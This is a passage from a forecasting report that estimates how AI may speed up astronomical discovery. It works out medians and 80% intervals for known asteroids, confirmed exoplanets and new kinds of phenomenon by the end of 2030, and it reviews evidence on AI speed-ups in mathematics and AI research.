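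The share p matters just as much. If AI did 98% of the work instead of 80%, the limit in the third row would rise from 5 to 50. Much of the dispute about steep forecasts is therefore about whether AI can do the last few percent of research. Amodei expects AI to direct robots and invent new experimental methods, which would keep raising p. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti expect this to take a long time. In their later paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they use the American record of automation to project the effects of automating both production and research. In their projections, growth speeds up only gradually over decades, because people still do some essential tasks and improve at them slowly. These projections could be too slow if AI spreads through research faster than earlier machines spread through factories.

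### Mathematics and AI research

Mathematics has the steepest measured rise in AI's ability to do a science. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

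Forecasts of a score like this should use its odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. An exponential fitted to the score itself would have a doubling time of just over three months and predict an impossible score of nearly 200% by early 2027. The odds rose from 1:19 to about 41:1 in 14 months, a factor of more than 700, so they doubled roughly every six weeks. At that rate, the score takes about nine months to go from 10% to 90%. A forecaster who saw a score of 10% and assumed there were years to prepare would have been badly wrong.

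The score measures how well AI solves problems whose answers people already know, not the rate of new theorems. AI has since settled famous open problems too, so the ability carries over to real research. But a forecast of discovery depends on the yearly rate, which a few famous results don't establish. Mathematicians could measure that rate by listing open problems in advance and counting how many are solved each year.

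AI research should also be among the easiest sciences to speed up, because its experiments run on computers, but the measured gains are far below tenfold. The independent evaluator METR (2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That figure measures how much of the work agents can do alone, not how much faster the research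 goes. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later, Google DeepMind's chief called AI's help in building new models a major factor in the company's recent gains. The only estimate of an overall speed-up is thus about twofold, even though AI research has few of astronomy's delays. The speed-up could grow quickly if agents keep taking over more of the work.

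### How much of this could carry over to astronomy

The main reason to doubt that astronomy will follow mathematics is that its results can take much longer to check. A computer can check a formal proof within minutes or hours, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts, keep the ones that work and learn from them without waiting for anyone. In astronomy, if the system proposes that a faint signal comes from a planet, somebody may have to observe the star for months to find out, so the system gets fewer corrections and gets them later.

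Some tasks in astronomy have answers that a computer can check immediately. For example, an AI system could improve its search methods overnight by testing them on simulated planet signals added to real data. Progress on such tasks could be nearly as fast as in mathematics, but it would stop once the system had found everything detectable in the data, and it would not establish whether a strange new signal was real.

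Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) argue for a larger effect in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*. Most of them are cosmologists, and some helped to build Denario, a system of AI agents that reads papers, writes code and tests hypotheses. They argue that even where the speed of experiments limits progress, AI can compare proposed theories with far more past results than any person could and help to design a better next experiment. In one trial that needed no new observations, Denario worked out which hidden symmetries keep certain alternative theories of gravity free of a mathematical fault.

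They expect AI to transform the pace of discovery in fields that depend heavily on data and simulations, including cosmology and particle physics. Amodei used particle physics as an example of where more intelligence doesn't help. Both could be right about different kinds of discovery. AI can produce many more theories and test them against existing measurements, but if ten of them fit equally well, only a new measurement can show which is correct. The number of published explanations in astronomy might then rise tenfold while the number of settled questions hardly changes.

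AI agents also make it easy to ask new questions of old data, but clearing a backlog raises the discovery rate only for a while. New instruments would raise it for longer, and AI might help design those too. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used an automated search to design detectors for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that colliding black holes send out. In simulations, many of the designs outperformed the best comparable human designs. Small improvements in range are valuable because the number of detectable collisions grows with the volume of space a detector covers. A detector that reached 2.15 times as far would cover ten times the volume and find roughly ten times as many collisions a year.

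Designing better detectors is the most plausible way for AI to cause a lasting tenfold rise in an astronomical discovery rate, since it increases the flow of new data as well as the speed of analysis. But funding a large detector, building it and getting it working usually takes many years. If AI produced an excellent design in 2027, most of the extra discoveries would probably come after 2036, when Amodei's latest deadline will have passed.

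## Combine the estimates in a worked forecast

Growth curves, yield simulations, measured effects of AI and limits on follow-up often give different numbers, which a forecaster has to combine into one. The forecast below does this for three counts at the end of 2030. The calculation is original to this report, and some of its inputs are judgments that another forecaster could reasonably change.

| Count | Median | 80% interval |
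|---|---|---|
| Known asteroids | 4.1 million | 3.2 to 5.1 million |
| Confirmed exoplanets | 9,600 | 8,400 to 12,100 |
| New kinds of phenomenon first reported in 2027–2030 | 1 | 0 to 3 |

The true number should be as likely to fall above the median as below it. It should fall inside an 80% interval four times in five.

### What will settle the forecast

A resolution rule states in writing which source will settle a forecast, and when. The asteroid forecast needs a very precise rule because the count depends on which table is used. On 7 November 2026, the University of Maryland's copy of the Minor Planet Center's database held 1,584,629 objects in one table, 1,593,981 in another and 1,618,704 in a third. The number of rows in the first table, mpc_orbits, on 31 December 2030 will settle this forecast.

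The forecast would be very different if it counted only numbered asteroids, whose orbits are known well enough to predict far into the future. There are 895,910 of them, and the Minor Planet Center's *Newsletter* (2025) gives a pace of about 20,000 more per monthly circular. At that pace, fifty more circulars would bring the total to only about 1.9 million, however many asteroids Rubin finds.

The exoplanet forecast will be judged against the number of confirmed planets on the NASA Exoplanet Archive home page on 31 December 2030. The starting value is the October count of 6,445.

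No catalogue lists new kinds of phenomenon, so the best substitute may be the Unified Astronomy Thesaurus, the standard terms that astronomy journals use to label papers. The count starts at zero, and a class of object or event is added if its first clear report appears between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030 and the thesaurus has an entry for it by the end of 2032. The extra two years allow for slow recognition.

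### Asteroids

Johnston's Archive, which one person compiles, gives the number of known minor planets at the start of each year. The total grew by 5.4% a year from 2011 to 2016 and by 7.7% a year from 2021 to 2026. If it grew at those rates for the 4.15 years from 7 November 2026, it would reach 2.0 to 2.2 million.

The same series shows how far to trust such a curve. Each row below extends the growth rate of the previous five years over the next four years.

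| Forecast made at the start of | For the start of | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2020 | 864,000 | 854,000 | +1% |
| 2017 | 2021 | 871,000 | 1,027,000 | −15% |
| 2021 | 2025 | 1,392,000 | 1,424,000 | −2% |
| 2022 | 2026 | 1,648,000 | 1,489,000 | +11% |

Errors of 10% to 15% are respectable, but Rubin had contributed almost nothing in those years. The yield simulation by Kurlander and colleagues leads to a far higher number. Their totals for near-Earth objects, main-belt asteroids, Jupiter's Trojans (which share its orbit) and objects beyond Neptune add up to 5.36 million known by the end of the survey, which leaves 3.78 million to add. Rubin should make 70% of its discoveries in the first two years. If the rest are spread evenly over the other eight, it will have made about 80% by the end of 2030. The total would then be 4.6 million if every discovery entered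 the catalogue immediately.

So far, discoveries aren't reaching the expected rate. The mpc_orbits table grew by 3,230 objects in the 15 days to 7 November, or about 215 a day from all the world's telescopes. EarthSky reports that scientists expected Rubin alone to find about 11,000 every two to three nights in the survey's early years.

This is partly because Rubin's finds need checking. Rubin Observatory's *Rubin Solar System February 2026 Updates* (2026) lists 20,710 candidate discoveries in three batches sent that month. By April the Minor Planet Center had confirmed just over 11,000 new asteroids from Rubin's early data, according to the University of Washington (2026). If they all came from those batches, the center had confirmed 53% of the candidates in about two months. The Minor Planet Center's *Newsletter* (2026) describes a separate pipeline for Rubin, an extra stage of manual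 vetting, and several hundred cases in which a "new" object might be a known one.

Outsiders' searches face a tighter limit. Rubin Observatory's *Guidance for submitting Rubin (X05) Solar System discoveries to the MPC* (2026), posted on 1 December, asks astronomers not to submit general finds from the alert stream until the error rate is better understood. Rubin must approve anything they submit. Mario Jurić, who wrote the guidance, is building an automated system and hopes that in "weeks, not months" submissions will go out within minutes of discovery.

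The median forecast requires about 1,680 new asteroids a day until the end of 2030. The standard pipeline for linking detections handles 500 to 1,000 submissions a day, which is too few. The special pipeline could keep up if it processed slightly more than one batch like February's each week. That seems achievable over four years, so the forecast uses 80% as the share of finds that will be in the table by the deadline, with a range from 64% to 100%.

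The factor for AI is small, 1.00 to 1.10, because the simulation already assumes good conventional software. AI would most likely contribute by linking detections that Rubin's own search leaves unlinked. People already do this with older data. In 2025 the Minor Planet Center accepted 58,116 new objects found this way, 31,708 of them from one contributor, A. Doppler. A factor of 1.10 would mean roughly 73,000 extra asteroids a year, somewhat more than that 2025 total.

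| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids still to be added in ten years | 3.02 million | 3.78 million | 4.73 million |
| Share found by the end of 2030 | 70% | 80% | 92% |
| Speed-up factor for AI | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Share in the official table by then | 64% | 80% | 100% |

Each factor has about a 10% chance of being below its low value and a 10% chance of being above its high one. The 25% margin on the first reflects the fact that Kurlander and colleagues had to shrink their model of the main belt by 20% to match recent observations. The central estimate is

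3.78 million × 0.80 × 1.05 × 0.80 = 2.54 million new asteroids

and adding the 1.58 million already known gives 4.12 million.

### From four ranges to one interval

Multiplying the four low values gives 1.35 million new asteroids, and multiplying the four high values gives 4.79 million. That range is too wide because, if the factors are independent, the chance that all four fall below their low values is one in 10,000.

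Errors in factors that multiply are easier to handle as ratios. The first factor could be 1.25 times too high or 1.25 times too low, and on a logarithmic scale those are equal steps in opposite directions. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, so the errors combine in the usual way, by adding squares:

ln F = √((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …)

Each f is the ratio of a factor's high value to its central one, and F is the same ratio for the product. The ratios are 1.25, 1.15, 1.05 and 1.25, so F = 1.42. Dividing and multiplying the central estimate of 2.54 million new asteroids by 1.42 gives an 80% interval of 1.79 to 3.60 million, and the total is 3.4 to 5.2 million.

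A random simulation gives the same answer and can include complications that the formula can't. For each factor, a spreadsheet draws a value

x = m × f^(z/1.28)

where m is the central value and z is a random number from the standard bell curve, 80% of which lies between −1.28 and 1.28. It multiplies the four values and adds the starting count. After 10,000 repetitions, the forecaster sorts the results and takes the 1,000th and the 9,000th as the ends of the interval.

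The share of finds in the table can't exceed 100%, so any higher draw must be set to 100%, which lowers the top of the interval to 5.1 million. The formula also gives almost no chance of a total below 2.5 million, which is overconfident for a plan that depends on one telescope and one small office. If 5% of the runs include a disaster that keeps the total below three million, such as a two-year shutdown, the bottom of the interval falls from 3.4 to 3.2 million. The interval would also widen if the factors went wrong together, for example if faulty images both reduced the number of finds and made the rest harder to check.

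### Exoplanets

The growth curve is the best starting point for exoplanets. Since 2015, astronomers have confirmed between 290 and 550 planets a year, depending on the period, and about 420 a year recently. At those rates, the total would reach 7,700 to 8,800 in 4.2 years.

Yield simulations and candidate lists allow for far more planets. A cautious estimate of the real planets in data already collected includes 1,500 from Gaia, 3,000 from the T16 Project and half of TESS's 4,835 unconfirmed candidates. A generous estimate includes 7,500 from Gaia, 5,000 from T16 and all of the TESS candidates. Confirming all of these planets would bring the catalogue to between 13,000 and 24,000, so its growth through 2030 is limited by how fast astronomers can check candidates.

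That limit could loosen suddenly, as it did with the Kepler batch of 2016, so the forecast has two parts. The first is ordinary confirmations, which continue at 420 a year, give or take a factor of 1.45, and which AI multiplies by 1.0 to 1.44. The bottom of the AI range reflects ExoMiner++, which added 2% to the list of candidates. The top reflects the gain of about 1.4 if astronomers could safely skip the candidates it rejects. The second part is a batch of planets from Gaia or a new validation method. The central estimate for this batch is 800 planets, with a range of 200 to 3,200, and it is the least certain judgment in the forecast.

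420 × 4.2 × 1.2 + 800 = 2,920 new planets

The range for the batch runs from a quarter of 800 to four times 800, so an ordinary plus-or-minus error can't describe it. If the range were written as 800 ± 2,400, its lower end would be minus 1,600 new planets.

This forecast adds two uncertain numbers, so the formula for products is not enough and the interval has to come from a simulation or equivalent numerical calculation. The result is a median of 9,600 and an 80% interval of 8,400 to 12,100. The median is higher than 6,445 + 2,920 because the batch can exceed its central value by much more than it can fall short. The interval assumes that Gaia's fifth release, which is forecast to yield 120,000 planets, comes too late to add many confirmed planets by the deadline.

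### New kinds of phenomenon

Harwit's list shows an average of 0.56 new kinds of astronomical phenomena a year for 1954–1978. The rate was 0.32 a year in the previous 25 years and one a year in the busiest stretch. A rate of 0.56 a year would produce about 2.2 first reports in four years.

Nobody can run a yield simulation for objects of an unknown kind, but the rule from radio astronomy, about three new kinds for each tenfold gain in sensitivity, offers a rough check. According to Kurlander and colleagues, the two surveys that found a large share of the known asteroids reached magnitudes of 21.5 to 22, while a single Rubin image reaches about 24. Each magnitude is a factor of 2.5 in brightness, so Rubin detects objects six to ten times fainter. The rule therefore gives 2.4 to 3 new kinds over the life of the survey. The rule comes from a different part of the spectrum, and this estimate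 covers only one new telescope, but the two estimates are similar in size.

The forecast gives AI a factor of 1.0 to 1.2 because no machine search has yet produced a confirmed new kind. Follow-up and recognition are a larger obstacle, and it assumes that 40% to 90% of the new kinds will have a thesaurus entry in time.

0.56 × 4 × 1.1 × 0.6 = 1.5 expected

For a count this small, the simulation needs a second random step. After drawing an expected number from the range above, it draws an actual number, because chance alone can turn an expected 1.5 into none or four. The chances are about 25% for none, 29% for one, 20% for two, 12% for three and 13% for more. The range from 0 to 3 covers 87% rather than 80% because a range of whole numbers rarely covers exactly 80%.

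### Which assumption matters most

The next table moves one input at a time from its low value to its high one and leaves the others at their centres.

| Input | Asteroids | Exoplanets | New kinds expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at their centres | 4.12 million | 9,360 | 1.5 |
| Simulated yield | 3.6 to 4.8 million | – | – |
| Share found by the end of 2030 | 3.8 to 4.5 million | – | – |
| Share accepted or recognised in time | 3.6 to 4.8 million | – | 1.0 to 2.2 |
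| Underlying discovery rate | – | 8,710 to 10,310 | 0.8 to 2.6 |
| One large batch | – | 8,760 to 11,760 | – |
| AI | 4.0 to 4.3 million | 9,010 to 9,790 | 1.3 to 1.6 |

AI matters least in all three columns because its ranges are narrow. Those ranges come from measured effects, and someone who expects a sudden change could widen them. If ordinary exoplanet confirmations sped up tenfold, the catalogue would reach almost 25,000 planets by the end of 2030. That is more than the generous estimate of planets in existing data, so it would require new data as well as much faster follow-up. A total above 15,000 without a huge batch from Gaia would be good evidence for the steeper forecasts.

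### Early signs

| Check on | What to look at | Raise the forecast if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | Rubin's automated submission system | It accepts general finds | Those finds are still on hold |
| 31 December 2027 | Objects in mpc_orbits | Above 3.2 million | Below 2.0 million |
| 31 December 2027 | Confirmed exoplanets | Above 7,500 | Below 6,800 |
| 31 December 2028 | Confirmed planets discovered with Gaia | More than 800 | Fewer than 100 |
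| 31 December 2028 | New classes reported since January 2027 that five independent papers discuss | Two or more | None |

Deciding the size of each change in advance also helps. If mpc_orbits is below two million at the end of 2027, the share accepted by the deadline should drop from 80% to about 60%, which brings the central forecast down to 3.5 million. If Gaia has produced fewer than 100 confirmed planets by the end of 2028, the central batch should drop from 800 to 200 and the exoplanet total to about 8,760. If nobody reports a new kind in the first two years, that should lower the last forecast only slightly, because there is about a 30% chance of it happening even if the forecast is right.

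Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026) reports that the telescope did not observe for eleven nights in November while engineers repaired the camera's cooling system. That is 0.7% of the nights between the start of the survey and the end of 2030, too few to justify changing the forecast. A six-month shutdown would take up 11% and would justify lowering the share found.

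### Score the result

A forecaster could be right every time by giving absurdly wide ranges, so a scoring rule has to penalise both width and misses. The interval score does this. For an 80% interval from l to u,

score = (u − l) + 10 × (distance by which the result falls outside)

and a lower score is better. The 10 suits an interval that should miss on each side one time in ten. Raising the upper end by one planet always costs one point, and it saves ten points whenever the result lies above the interval. These balance when the chance of a result above the interval is 10%, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

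Suppose a rival trusts the growth curve alone and gives 7,700 to 8,800 exoplanets as an 80% interval.

| Planets at the end of 2030 | Score for 8,400 to 12,100 | Score for 7,700 to 8,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,500 | 3,700 | 1,100 |
| 9,000 | 3,700 | 3,100 |
| 10,000 | 3,700 | 13,100 |
| 13,000 | 12,700 | 43,100 |

If the count turns out to be 9,000 planets, the rival forecaster scores better even though 9,000 falls outside their interval, because the miss is small and the interval is narrow. One result can't establish who is the better forecaster, so it makes sense to score many. Taking logarithms of all the numbers before scoring keeps the asteroid counts, which run into the millions, from dominating the overall score.

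### How well people and AI have done

Forecasts of scientific results seldom come with both a date and probabilities, so few human forecasts can be graded. Arbesman and Laughlin's prediction of a habitable planet is one that can, and its results were mixed. They also repeated their analysis on the data available at the end of each year from 2001 to 2010 to see what date it would have given, a check that more forecasters should copy. They disclosed that their fitted curves were extremely sensitive to the starting values they gave the computer.

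AI systems have a larger forecasting record, and so far it is poor. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on more than 17,000 questions built from 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. GPT-5.4 picked the right method from four options 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 49% on predicting whether a stated advance would happen, and the best of the six models scored 53%. Always answering no would have scored 57%.

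The models also predicted advances too late, GPT-5.4 by nine and a half months on average and the older GPT-4o by three years. For example, researchers found that a certain type of opioid drug could strengthen pain relief in mice without further slowing their breathing. GPT-5.4 predicted that finding for November 2029, almost four years after it actually appeared.

Some of this lateness probably comes from the test's design, because every date question concerned something that had happened by March 2026. A good forecaster in 2024 would have given many of those advances a fair chance of taking until 2029 or failing altogether, and so would look late on a list made up only of successes. The yes-or-no questions may also be a weak test of foresight. GPT-5.4 did no better than chance even on papers published before its training data ended, so part of the difficulty was telling a true result from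 a slightly altered one. Giving the models more of the earlier literature helped but didn't close the gap. All six models are also older than today's strongest ones.

The questions were about single results, but a forecast of discovery rates needs totals. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that with a benchmark built around 98,000 AI research papers. Two of its seven tasks are about trends in whole topics.

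The results of Wu and colleagues suggest using models for only part of a forecast like the one above. A model that is good at recognising plausible methods could list ways astronomers might confirm a large batch of Gaia planets by 2030. The probabilities should come from past rates until models get better at predicting whether and when things happen.
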